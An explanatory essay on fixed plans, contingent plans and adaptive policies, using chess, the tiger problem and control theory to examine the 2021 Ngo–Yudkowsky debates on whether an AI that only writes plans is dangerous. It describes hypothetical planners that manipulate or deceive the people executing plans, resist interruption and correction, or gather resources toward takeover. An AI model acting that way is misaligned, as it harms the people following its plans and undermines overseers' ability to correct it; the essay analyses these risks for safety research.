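# Fixed plans and adaptive policies: where the danger lies when an AI only writes the plan

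## Fixed plans, contingent plans, programs and agents

An AI system can change the world by acting directly, for instance by sending commands to other computers, or by writing plans that people carry out. Writers on AI safety have long discussed the second arrangement as a way to use a capable machine without letting it act. They often call a machine that only writes plans *non-agentic*, meaning that it lacks some part of what makes a system an agent, though they disagree about which part. The word fits better when the plan is a plain list of steps than when it also covers what to do if a step fails or a competitor responds. People who follow the second kind of plan to the letter will react to events much as the machine might have done itself, so it is unclear whether this arrangement avoids building an agent.

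The *source* is the AI system that produces the plan, and the *executor* is the person or machine that carries it out. *Run time* is when the executor carries out the plan, as opposed to when the source writes it. *Search* means comparing possible plans or actions by their predicted results and choosing those that score well. The *composite* is the plan, its executors and any later advice from the source, taken together. It may behave like an agent even if the source alone does not.

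### A chess player with a machine's instructions

Suppose a person who barely knows the rules of chess plays a strong opponent, with help from a machine that plays well. The help could take four forms.

The machine could print a list of moves before the game, from the first to the fortieth. Such a list is a *fixed plan*, or open-loop plan, which is a sequence of actions settled in advance that no observation changes. LaValle (2020), in *A Plan and Its Execution*, says a sequence of actions is enough when the effects of the actions are completely predictable. Chess opponents are rarely predictable. If the opponent captures the bishop on move five and the list has the bishop moving on move nine, the person can't follow the list any further. A list can still win against a predictable opponent. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a chess program with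 no random element always makes the same move in the same position, so anyone who beats it once can repeat the same moves and beat it again. Animals can follow fixed plans too. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, by Russell and Norvig, describes a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle carries on and mimes plugging the nest without it.

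The machine could instead print a book of replies, in which the person looks up the opponent's latest move and plays the answer beside it. This is a *contingent plan*, which has a branch for each foreseen observation. Chess masters play their openings from memory in roughly this way, and Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings for a computer to follow until the opponent deviates. But the book grows quickly with the number of moves it covers. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so a book that answers every sequence of five opposing moves needs around 24 million lines. He also considered a complete "dictionary" with the correct move for every position, and estimated its length at roughly 10^43 entries.

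Such a dictionary would be a *policy*, which is any rule that assigns an action to each history of observations. *Defining a plan* (LaValle, 2020) writes a policy that needs only the current state as a function π: X → U, where X is the set of possible states and U the set of actions. A fixed plan is the special case in which the action depends only on the step number, so the list of moves is also a policy, one that ignores the board. Policies over full histories are much larger than policies over states. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 10^150 entries or more, because it has a separate entry for every sequence of observations the player might have made. The smaller dictionary is enough for chess, because the current position, recorded with a few facts such as castling rights, holds nearly everything that matters. A doctor following a treatment plan usually needs the history of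 observations as well.

The third form of help is a procedure that the person works through with pencil and paper at every turn. This is a *program*, a policy written with loops and calculations rather than as a list of branches. In research on robot planning, Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, treated plans for a robot with sensors as programs, and defined planning as finding a program that the robot knows at the outset will lead to its goal.

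For chess, Shannon described a suitable procedure:

1. List your legal moves, and for each of them list the opponent's possible replies.
2. Score each resulting position by a formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, minus the same for the opponent's pieces, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns.
3. For each of your moves keep only the lowest score, on the assumption that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for you.
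4. Play the move whose lowest score is highest.

Shannon's small example has three moves with three replies each. The lowest scores among the replies to each move are +1, −7 and −6, so the procedure selects the move that guarantees at least +1. With 30 moves and 30 replies to each, the person has about 900 positions to score at each turn, which is tedious but possible. Alan Turing tested a chess program with pencil and paper in 1947, doing the computation himself, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations. At one evaluation a minute, a single move would take the person about 1,900 years.

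Finally, the person could phone the machine at every turn, describe the board and play the move it gives. This is *replanning*, which means returning to the source during execution for new instructions based on new observations. The calls can be less frequent, and someone who phones only every tenth move and gets ten moves each time is playing a series of short fixed plans.

The book, the procedure and the telephone line all provide *feedback*, also known as a closed loop, which means that the observed results of earlier actions change later actions. The list provides none. The three arrangements with feedback could produce the same game. Suppose the machine on the telephone computes its moves by Shannon's procedure. The person with the pencil will arrive at the same moves, more slowly, and so will a person with the book if someone filled it in by running the procedure on every position.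 Russell and Norvig distinguish the *agent function*, which is the mapping from observations to actions, from the *agent program*, which is the mechanism that produces it. A reader can learn something about the agent function from a record of the game, but very little about the agent program.

### The five steps of an agent

The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Advanced nonagent*, last edited in 2016 by AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists the steps a standard agent performs. The agent observes reality, builds a model from its observations, uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions or policies, chooses among them based on the value of those effects, and carries out its choice. It then observes the actual results, updates the model and considers new policies. The table shows who performs each step in the chess game, and when.

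| Step | List of moves | Book of replies | Procedure by hand | Telephone line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Nobody uses the opponent's moves | Person, every turn | Person, every turn | Person looks and reports, every turn |
| Model | Machine, before the game | Machine, before the game | Machine supplies rules and scoring before the game; person updates the position | Machine, every turn |
| Forecast | Machine, before the game | Machine, before the game | Person, by calculation, every turn | Machine, every turn |
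| Choose | Machine, before the game | Machine, before the game; person looks up the result | Person, by the written rule, every turn | Machine, every turn |
| Act | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Repeat | Acting only | Observing and acting | All five steps, with rules and scoring unchanged | All five steps, and the machine can revise its model |

With the list and the book, all forecasting and choosing is done before the first move, but with the procedure it happens during the game, while the source is switched off. The person following the procedure need not understand the game or even want to win it, because the pencil calculations carry out the look-ahead. Other programs react to what they observe without forecasting anything. Russell and Norvig give an example for a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares: if the current square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square.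 A plan that is a program may therefore or may not involve search at run time.

The procedure and the telephone line differ in the last row. A machine on the telephone might conclude after ten moves that this opponent handles knights badly, and play differently from then on. Shannon conceded that his program would not learn from its mistakes, and a person working through it changes the position on the paper but never the scoring formula. Russell and Norvig's sphex wasp has the same limitation. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times. The wasp adapts more than the beetle does, because it responds to the displaced caterpillar, but nothing it observes changes the plan itself.

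Even though the person does everything in the row marked "Act", the machine could still be an agent in some of the four cases. The Arbital entry explains why. It describes a "planning oracle", an AI that writes plans for people, as a loop broken at the fifth step and changed at the fourth, so that the oracle picks the plan that would turn out best *assuming that people carry it out*. Without that change, the text the machine prints is its action, and the people who read it are part of the environment it steers. In the chess game, such a machine might pass over the best move, a queen sacrifice, because a nervous beginner would refuse to play it. It might also add a false reassurance to make the beginner comply.

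Current usage emphasizes the loop. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, settled on defining agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). This definition excludes a language model that writes a list or a book and then stops, but includes one on the telephone if a person who moves pieces and reports back counts as a tool. Russell and Norvig are wary of relying on such classifications. They treat "agent" as a way to analyze systems, and note that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after someone types 2 + 2, though the description would teach us little. On that view, the rows of the table are more informative than a yes or no for each column.

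### Optimization, and when it is dangerous

People fear agents largely because they are good at getting results, and plans can be good at this too. *Optimization* means steering towards outcomes that would be improbable by chance. The essay *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes an onlooker who watches people read a manual and drive to a store for an oddly shaped piece of metal. The people are fixing a tractor, but the onlooker sees nothing remarkable until a huge quantity of corn later grows nearby. The onlooker can tell from the corn that the people had been steering towards something.

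Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure this. Optimization power in bits is the number of times one must halve 1 to reach the probability that a random process would produce an outcome at least as good as the actual one. A footnote in Shannon's paper gives a chess example in which a player who makes random legal moves has a chance of the order of 10^−75 of beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion. If a beginner beats Botvinnik by following a machine's instructions, the win therefore represents about 250 bits of optimization power. The number depends on the comparison, and the same win would count for far fewer bits if compared with the results of an average club player. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore starts from an explicit default distribution over outcomes.

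The measure applies to plans as well as outcomes. A plan is highly optimized if its expected result is improbably good compared with those of all possible plans, and a written chess plan can meet that standard before anyone makes a move. Yudkowsky also observes that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, optimized once, whereas the program had to optimize anew in each game. The book of replies differs from the procedure in a similar way, because the machine has done all the optimizing for the book in advance, while much of the optimizing for the procedure remains to be done during play.

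Optimization is dangerous only when the outcome it steers towards, or the means it uses, harms people. Two hundred and fifty bits of optimization used to win a chess game by legal moves hurt nobody. Russell and Norvig give an example of a badly chosen target, a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up, and so does best by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. If a hospital scored points for patients discharged, the best-scoring plan would send sick people home. A plan can also pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. A search confined to legal chess moves will find only chess moves, but a search over everything a person could do in the room might find that putting a sedative in the opponent's coffee wins more reliably than any opening. That step could appear in a fixed list of actions as easily as in advice over the telephone. In 2021, the AI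 researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the danger then lies mainly in finding such a plan or in carrying it out.

### Where a reaction is computed

Once the opponent acts, something has to determine the next move from what they did. The plan can already specify the response, the executor can work it out, or the source of the plan can be consulted again.

The book and the procedure both put the reaction in the plan. The person looks up one answer and works out the other, but that difference doesn't matter here because the written rule determines the move in both cases and the person only follows it. A simple test is whether a second person with the same text would play the same move. If so, the plan determined it.

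The executor works out the reaction wherever the instructions leave a gap. This happens when the opponent makes a move the book doesn't cover, when the list calls for an illegal move, or when the text gives only a general direction such as "attack on the king's side". A grandmaster and a beginner would follow that direction very differently because each would have to choose the moves. With the telephone line, the source works out the reaction, so cutting the line removes it.

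Most real plans would mix the three. A plan for launching a product might contain a branch for a rival's price cut, leave complaints to the judgement of the staff, and require a new consultation with the AI if sales fall by half. A reader can predict more from some of these clauses than from others. LaValle notes that once a policy is given, we know what action will follow from any future state, even though we don't know which state will occur. This is true of the price cut, because the plan specifies the response. It is true of a program only as far as someone has time to work through it. Shannon remarked that the designer of a chess program could in principle calculate its every move, but that this would take far too long in practice. For the complaints and the fall in sales, the plan specifies only who will decide.

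## Whether the danger comes from finding the plan or from carrying it out

Ngo and Yudkowsky had their 2021 disagreement on a chat server run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. His colleague Nate Soares moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky reached the subject of written plans on 8 September. Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat anything he said there as his main argument, since he was answering Ngo's particular questions.

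A good part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ngo comes from their having different plans in mind. Yudkowsky thinks that once one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to do so within three months to two years, so the first group must use its AI for something drastic enough to stop them. He was therefore talking about plans far beyond what people could devise, while Ngo was talking about systems only somewhat better than people at planning and research.

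### Plans for people to look at

Ngo suggested that training might produce a system that makes much better plans than any human but is purely "epistemic", meaning concerned with knowing things rather than doing them. Yudkowsky didn't see what was epistemic about a system that searches through possible futures and outputs the routes to high-scoring ones. Ngo answered that the system only writes the plans down for humans to look at and doesn't carry them out.

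Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system uses to pick the plans that people see, and why it should matter that its output passes through people before it affects the world. Suppose an AI designs microscopic machines and encodes the design as a DNA sequence. A laboratory would make the same molecules whether the AI sent it the sequence directly or people read the sequence off a screen and retyped it into an email.

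The example is convincing because the people in it can't tell what the sequence will do, and a different typist would send the same email. It doesn't show how much protection people would provide if they understood the plan and could refuse parts of it.

Ngo then compared the planner to the brain's visual cortex, which recognizes objects without choosing them for their consequences, and asked why a planning system couldn't output plans in the same way. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the reply. Ngo guessed that it would be about training, since a system whose plans are scored by people may become good at earning high scores instead of making good plans. Yudkowsky said that a search for plans that make people press "approve" would still be a search for results, but he was willing to suppose the builders had avoided this problem. The system would still be writing plans that lead to high-scoring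 outcomes when people follow them, because that is what a plan is for. He compared a planner that is indifferent to outcomes to "nonwet water". He thought the danger was in the work people want done, however the system does it.

### The time machine

Yudkowsky used a time-travel story he had written to separate this danger from anything mental. In the story, history has to be consistent, so the only events that can happen are those that lead to the traveler going back and causing them. The people who built the time machine die, because they would have stopped the journey if they had lived. Their deaths result from the consistency requirement, and no mind has to plan them.

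Yudkowsky later told people to imagine a paperclip maximizer (a stock example of an AI whose only goal is more paperclips) as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. Such a machine has no beliefs or desires. If some output would lead to its programmers' deaths and then to more paperclips, he says, that is a fact about the world and is true whatever kind of machine finds the output.

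In the chess game, the time machine's only criterion for printing a text would be that the beginner goes on to win. One such text is a list of forty moves to which this opponent, on this day, happens to reply badly. A fixed plan would then be enough, without any feedback. Another such text is a message so upsetting that the opponent resigns.

Yudkowsky concedes that even a superintelligence would be weaker than a time machine, which could pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery. A superintelligence would have to rig the draw. He uses the time machine to set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If we can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, we should expect a system much smarter than us to get at least that many.

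The time machine shows that a process can be dangerous without wanting anything. It is weaker evidence about real planners, because it tests its outputs against everything that will happen, while a real planner scores plans in a model that somebody or something had to build. The danger therefore depends on what the search covers as well as how strong it is. Shannon's chess procedure, for example, could never produce the upsetting message, because its model contains only a board.

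Ngo asked why a strong search shouldn't be limited or constrained. Yudkowsky answered that hard tasks contain many subproblems, and that training tends to find methods that work across all of them before it finds a separate method for each. For example, a system trained to drive red cars will be able to drive blue ones. He thought a planner confined to one subject was possible in principle, but he didn't know how to build one and didn't expect the first very capable systems to be like that. This is a prediction about training, and the time machine doesn't support it.

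### The hypothetical planner

Ngo next described a system that receives a situation and a goal and outputs a plan that leads from one to the other. People could give it a situation that nobody is in, such as needing to evacuate Pompeii in the year 79. The plan would work if someone in that situation used it, but the system isn't directing events in our world. Ngo distinguished this from an agent that directly tries to achieve goals in its actual situation. In his written summary two days later, he said that the planner does *consequentialist* reasoning without being a consequentialist. Consequentialist reasoning here means choosing things by their predicted results, and the term doesn't refer to the moral theory. To be a consequentialist in Ngo's sense, a system must also use its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its goals.

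Yudkowsky agreed that this idea was coherent and that such a system might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he doubted that training on imaginary situations would reliably produce it. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, yet humans care about many other things, and the trained system might likewise care about real situations as well as imaginary ones. He also argued that an output that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same to its readers here. Finally, anyone can turn the system into the dangerous planner, without changing its internals, by entering the actual world as the situation.

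Soares then raised an objection he expected from other listeners, without endorsing it himself. Even when applied to the actual world, the planner only outputs *descriptions* of plans that would work if executed, whereas the agent people fear executes them. Yudkowsky replied that this "is in fact a difference", but that one line of outer shell command would turn the planner into the frightening version. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer, and here it would pass the planner's output to something that carries it out.

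That is a fair description of plans that computers can execute. A plan that takes a thousand people has no such line, because someone must recruit the people, pay them and keep them working. But the difference Soares described may still be small in practice. A written plan does harm only if it is harmful when followed and someone follows it. If one in ten of a planner's plans would be disastrous, and people carry out one in five without knowing which are disastrous, then one plan in fifty ends in disaster. Restricting the AI to writing plans lowers the share carried out only if people leave plans unused.

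In a later conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in November 2021, Yudkowsky argued that this gains little when people mean to use the plans for something powerful enough to save the world. He said that if the plans are too weak to have large effects in human hands, the AI is about as useful as a rock. His argument is strong when people build a planner in order to do what it recommends, but weaker for everyday planning, where people often take one idea from a plan and discard the rest.

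### One percent on manipulation

Ngo also thought that a plan could be mostly cooperative towards the people who execute it, even if it contained something adversarial. Training might favor this if the system could give only a short, high-level description of what to do. Yudkowsky compared the idea to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and keeping only the good. He objected that a system that selects for results has no reason to separate its outputs that way. He also said he could easily write a very safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" But he argued that a short plan is useful only if it was hard to find, and that to find it the system must have understood many complicated things about the world.

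Ngo narrowed his question to systems only somewhat beyond human ability. He asked whether training could tilt them toward spending 99% of their time on the task and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never completes that thought.

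Whether he is right depends on how much thinking there is in total. If a design takes the equivalent of a thousand years of human thought, 1% is ten years, which is plenty of time to plan a murder. If it takes a forty-hour week, 1% is 24 minutes. Ngo was also talking about spending 1% on manipulating people, while Yudkowsky was talking about spending it on killing them. Plenty of human managers spend more than 1% of their time getting people to do things, so that much manipulation isn't necessarily deadly. Ngo's proposal looks reasonable for the systems he was describing, and Yudkowsky's answer looks right for the ones he had in mind.

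### Whether the planner must have a bad aim

Shah had understood Yudkowsky to mean that the plan itself is dangerous. To test this, he asked whether Yudkowsky or Shah himself, given enough extra intelligence, could write a plan that helps an alien civilization and leaves the aliens able to correct it. Soares replied that he could help them but wouldn't be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner, and Soares largely agreed. Soares said the problem would be mostly solved if someone had a powerful optimizer that only produced plans for reaching a given goal while remaining open to correction. He thought the hard part was aiming the optimizer in the first place.

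Shah later said he had misread the original claim as saying that any plan capable of building microscopic machines is dangerous, whatever its source. He thought that was obviously false if the source has good aims. He now took the claim to mean that reading a superintelligence's plan doesn't make people safer, because the superintelligence would have chosen a plan that convinced them. On this second reading, the danger comes from what the search selects for, so a well-aimed search is safe. Some people do defend the first reading, and they argue for it by counting plans.

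### The argument from the space of plans

A software developer who writes as Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrased a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. One can set out his argument like this:

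1. Only a tiny fraction of all possible plans would achieve a very hard goal.
2. Most of the plans that would achieve it acquire money, equipment, influence or other resources on the way, because these help with almost anything.
3. Most ways of acquiring resources on that scale harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans respect them by accident.
4. What a plan does depends on its steps, whoever wrote it and whoever executes it.

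Therefore, if all we know about a plan is that it would achieve a very hard goal, carrying it out would probably harm people, no matter who does it.

Wentworth points out that he has only listed plans and has said nothing about agents that choose them or act. He thinks that good plans are extremely rare and finding one is the hard part, but that people imagine an AI asked for 100 plans would produce about 50 reasonable ones.

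Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made a similar argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve something like running a copy of a human brain at high speed on a computer. He expects that executing the plan would very probably kill everyone.

The claim that few plans achieve hard goals is easy to support. For example, few lists of chess moves would beat a grandmaster, and few lists of laboratory steps would cure a disease.

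The claim about resources is less secure. Whether it holds depends on how much certainty the search is meant to achieve. A commenter on the Wentworth dialogue imagines an AI looking for the most reliable way to help someone win at chess. Recommending good moves is risky, since the player might have a heart attack or ignore the advice. So the AI tells the player to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that someone knows about his affair and loses on purpose. A search that keeps trying to raise the chance of success will take a step like this to get from 99% to 99.9%, but people who would accept any plan with a 90% chance don't need such a step.

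The resources someone starts with also matter. Another commenter observes that someone who already has enough resources and can see a solution just solves the problem, though he thinks this is rare for anything really worth doing. A cancer institute that already has laboratories, patients and money needs to acquire far less than an AI that starts with nothing.

Wentworth supports the claim about harm by arguing that it takes many bits to specify human values. If it took twenty yes-or-no choices to pick out the plans that respect them, about one plan in a million would do so by chance. But a plan can be harmless without reflecting human values. A book of chess replies contains nothing about fairness or suffering, and it is harmless because it affects only the board. The complexity of human values becomes a problem when a plan changes a large part of what people care about. The claim about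 harm is therefore only as strong as the claim that hard goals require huge amounts of resources.

The last premise is true of executors who follow instructions exactly, like the people who retype the DNA sequence. But if a nurse refuses to give the third dose, what happens no longer matches the plan.

### What "most plans" means when training picks the plan

"Most" has no meaning until we say how to count plans. If every text counts equally, long plans far outnumber short ones. With an alphabet of 27 characters, 26 of every 27 texts of up to 1,000 characters are exactly 1,000 characters long. Bensinger's weighting avoids this, but nobody proposes building a planner that draws texts at random under either rule. Training makes some plans far more likely than others, so we need to know which ones it favors.

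Suppose, to use invented numbers, that only one working plan in a million is harmless. If training makes the planner a hundred million times more likely to write any given harmless plan than any given harmful one, about 99% of its working plans will be harmless. Now suppose instead that training consists of people approving plans, and that they approve every harmless plan but also, by mistake, one harmful plan in a thousand. If the planner picks evenly from the plans they would approve, about 99.9% of its plans will still be harmful. Harmful plans are so much more numerous that even rare mistakes in approval leave most of the planner's plans harmful. Raemon has the same worry, and says it isn't obvious whether training an AI to output only reasonable-seeming plans makes the problem better or worse.

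People disagree about which of these cases is closer to real training. Shah thinks that many human values are already implicit in the internet text that language models learn to predict, and that training on human feedback stays fairly close to them. If so, the planner would be far from an even draw before anyone approves or rejects anything. Soares thinks training supports competence much more strongly than values, because every task a system practises rewards generally useful patterns of thought, but solving the tasks doesn't require the values we want.

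Counting plans can't settle whether the danger comes from finding a plan or from carrying it out. The counting argument does give good reason to distrust a search that selects plans only for success, even if no agent is involved. For a planner trained on human writing and judgments, the argument supplies a starting point, and the danger then depends on how far and how accurately training moves the planner from there.

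### Chess, mathematics and ten trillion dollars

Ngo objected from another direction in the comments under the dialogue. He took Wentworth's argument and replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
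- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem, that is, make powerful AI reliably do what people want
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure each time, but Ngo says it clearly fails for chess and very likely fails for the poem, and he guesses that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to suppose that it works for the galaxy. Why, then, would it also work for curing cancer? Humans need a lot of agency to cure diseases, but they are also poorly adapted to abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess. Perhaps less agentic systems could beat humans at curing cancer too.

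One reply was that danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while a billion-dollar company is hard and deeply connected to the world. Ngo said this made sense except for where the line was drawn, and asked why the danger wouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky.

Others replied that chess programs are safe because their builders can specify every possible move and exactly what counts as winning. A general AI that knows about the outside world could also consider putting a sedative in the opponent's coffee. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do undesirable things when given almost any task, but said he learned little from this because it applies to almost any task. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* system to manage a given task would be. He hoped for systems that are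 much better at science than at taking over the world, just as humans are much better at building civilizations than at proving theorems. He expected that this would eventually stop being enough, because systems would become so capable that they could take over easily even if they were better at other things.

Ngo's substitutions show that Wentworth's argument depends mostly on the words "very hard", and that nobody in the discussion could say how hard is hard enough, though they don't refute any of its premises. The replies offer a better criterion than difficulty, because it is easier to examine whether the search covers only moves in a closed domain or anything a person could do. By that criterion, "cure cancer" is several tasks. A search for molecules that bind to a protein resembles chess, and a search for ways to get a treatment through trials and to every patient on Earth resembles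 the company.

### Choosing plans for their own properties

A search doesn't have to score plans by outcomes alone. In Shah's summary of the debate, Ngo suggests, among other things, systems that make effective plans but aim at properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to a human user. Ngo reworded this to "systems with the primary aim of producing plans with certain properties", where the properties aren't just about outcomes in the world. A hospital could consider only treatment plans in which a doctor approves every dose and each step is reversible, and then choose the one with the best predicted recovery.

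Yudkowsky replied, in Shah's summary, that such systems are certainly possible but difficult to build, because these requirements tend to weaken the reasoning that makes plans effective, and that the first very capable AI probably won't meet them. Soares explained the difficulty by comparing a strong plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. To hit the target, the plan needs ways to refocus the beam when there is fog and redirect it when there are mirrors. People who try to stop or change the plan are obstacles too, like the fog and mirrors, so a plan that lets them intervene would have to overcome every obstacle except those people.

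This objection is strongest against adaptive plans. A fixed list of steps can't respond when someone interrupts it, so it can't treat the interruption as an obstacle to work around, like fog. It could still contain a step that makes interruption harder, such as locking the door on the first day, but that step would have to be in the list from the start. The hospital can also apply its rules more easily to a list than to a program, because it can check the steps one by one.

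### Searching over plans and steering during execution

During the September conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky accepted a distinction drawn by another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can generate and score many candidates before it settles on one, like an engineer simulating a thousand wing designs. A *control* process gets only one run and must steer as it goes, like a thermostat or a guided missile. Ngo's examples were a poet who thinks only a few words ahead yet ends up with a highly polished poem, and a footballer dribbling down the field. He asked whether this counts as search when the person considers so few possibilities. Yudkowsky responded with the time machine and didn't answer directly.

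He had come close to an answer earlier, when they discussed how a cat catches a mouse. A cat may do little explicit searching during the chase, but past selection has made it a good controller. Evolution shaped its brain, and each failed hunt adjusts it a little, so its automatic reactions all tend towards catching the mouse.

The same is true of plans. A source that writes a fixed list selects among whole sequences, and no control follows. If it writes a book of replies instead, it selects a controller, which the executor then operates without searching for anything. On the telephone line, selection and control alternate until the game ends.

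Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize different parts of this question. Yudkowsky said that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself, which would apply to a search for a list of steps as much as to any other search. In his notes on the conversation, Soares instead describes a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time because it includes general methods for spotting competitors, analyzing their psychology and putting pressure on their weak points. He finds such a plan frightening regardless of its source, because it contains ways of correcting its course and someone could have directed it at any goal. His claim is about this kind of control, which a list of forty steps settled in advance lacks.

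Soares also expects that in practice the system will replan as events unfold, since dealing with problems as they arise is easier than foreseeing them all. He counts this as a "plan" too, even when humans re-evaluate each new step along with the AI. In that arrangement, much of the work of finding the plan happens while people are already carrying it out.

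## How much a fixed sequence of actions can achieve

A fixed list of actions can't adapt to what happens along the way. How much someone loses by settling every step in advance varies enormously with the task. The best list may do as well as any agent could, or no better than doing nothing.

### Comparing the best list with the best policy

To compare plans, give every possible outcome a number, its *utility*, which is higher for better outcomes. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if someone follows the plan. Two quantities then matter:

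- V(fixed) is the highest expected utility of any fixed plan.
- V(policy) is the highest expected utility of any policy.

Every fixed plan is also a policy, so the value of the best policy, V(policy), is never smaller than V(fixed). Other policies can do worse than a fixed plan. For example, an investor who sells in every panic may do worse than one who follows a fixed schedule.

The two values are equal if the world is deterministic and the source knows the world's rules and starting state. The source can then work out what someone following the best policy would observe and do at each step, and write down the actions. Anyone who executes that list gets the same result as the policy. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) note in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that a robot in such a world doesn't need feedback. The values can also be equal in an uncertain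 world, if nothing the person might observe would change the best action. For example, reading the forecast doesn't help someone who will carry an umbrella regardless.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small example to show the value of observation. A person faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The person can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 each time and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

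In the original problem, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. The calculations are simpler if the person can open at most one door and can walk away for a payoff of zero.

| Plan | Form | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | Fixed | 0 |
| Open the left door | Fixed | −45 |
| Listen twice, then open the left door | Fixed | −47 |
| Listen once, then open the door with no tiger sounds | Contingent | −7.5 |
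| Listen twice, open a door only if both sounds agree, otherwise walk away | Contingent | +2.975 |
| Listen until one side is two sounds ahead, then open the other door | Program | about +3.99 |
| Listen until one side is three sounds ahead, then open the other door | Program | about +5.16 |

A fixed plan that opens a door opens the right one half the time, so the expected reward from opening is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Listening first only lowers the total, because the choice of door is already fixed. The best fixed plan is to walk away.

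In the fifth plan, the person listens twice. Both sounds are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. Otherwise the sounds disagree and the person leaves. The expected utility is therefore −2 + 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 = +2.975.

Opening a door after a single sound is worse than walking away. The wrong door loses ten times what the right one gains, so the person needs to be at least 91% sure before opening. One sound gives 85% confidence, and two that agree give about 97%. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule in the original, repeating game, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones, is to wait until one side leads by two sounds. With a single opening and no discounting, it is better to wait for a lead of three, which reduces the chance of meeting the tiger from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 183. The extra listening needed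 for a lead of four loses more than it saves.

The source may also know things that the person at the doors doesn't. If it is 97% sure that the tiger is on the right, it can write "open the left door" and expect 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. This fixed plan does better than any of the listening plans. A well-informed source can therefore get good results from a fixed plan where a less informed one would need feedback.

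### A limit on what observation can add

The tiger problem gives the value of feedback for one set of payoffs. A more general result measures control by how much it reduces uncertainty, measured as *entropy*. The entropy of a quantity X with possible values x is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a quantity whose value is certain has an entropy of zero.

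Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that feedback can reduce entropy further than control without feedback, but only by as much as the controller learns:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system being controlled, and C is the action the controller selects. In their example, the state is a single bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. The bit could represent a lamp in another room that is equally likely to be on or off, and the person wants it off.

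- ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy with feedback. Someone who looks at the lamp, and flips the switch only if it is on, is certain to leave it off. The entropy falls from one bit to zero, so ΔH(closed) is one bit.
- ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that an action chosen without looking can achieve. If nobody looks, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip, so ΔH(open) is zero.
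- I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between the lamp and the action, which is how much uncertainty about the lamp the observation removes. A clear look removes one bit. A glimpse that is right 85% of the time, like the sounds in the tiger problem, removes only about 0.39 bits, and leaves the lamp off 85% of the time.

If a master switch turns the lamp off from either position, the controller doesn't need to look first, and ΔH(open) is one bit. Looking as well would achieve nothing more, since the lamp has no more entropy to lose. The right-hand side of the inequality is an upper limit, and a controller may fall well short of it.

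The proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), a later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, treats a controller with feedback as a collection of controllers without it, one for each observation:

1. After looking, the controller is still uncertain about the state by H(X) − I(X;C) on average.
2. From then on it acts without further observation, so its action removes at most ΔH(open).
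3. Someone who knows which action the controller took is therefore left with an uncertainty of at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH(open).
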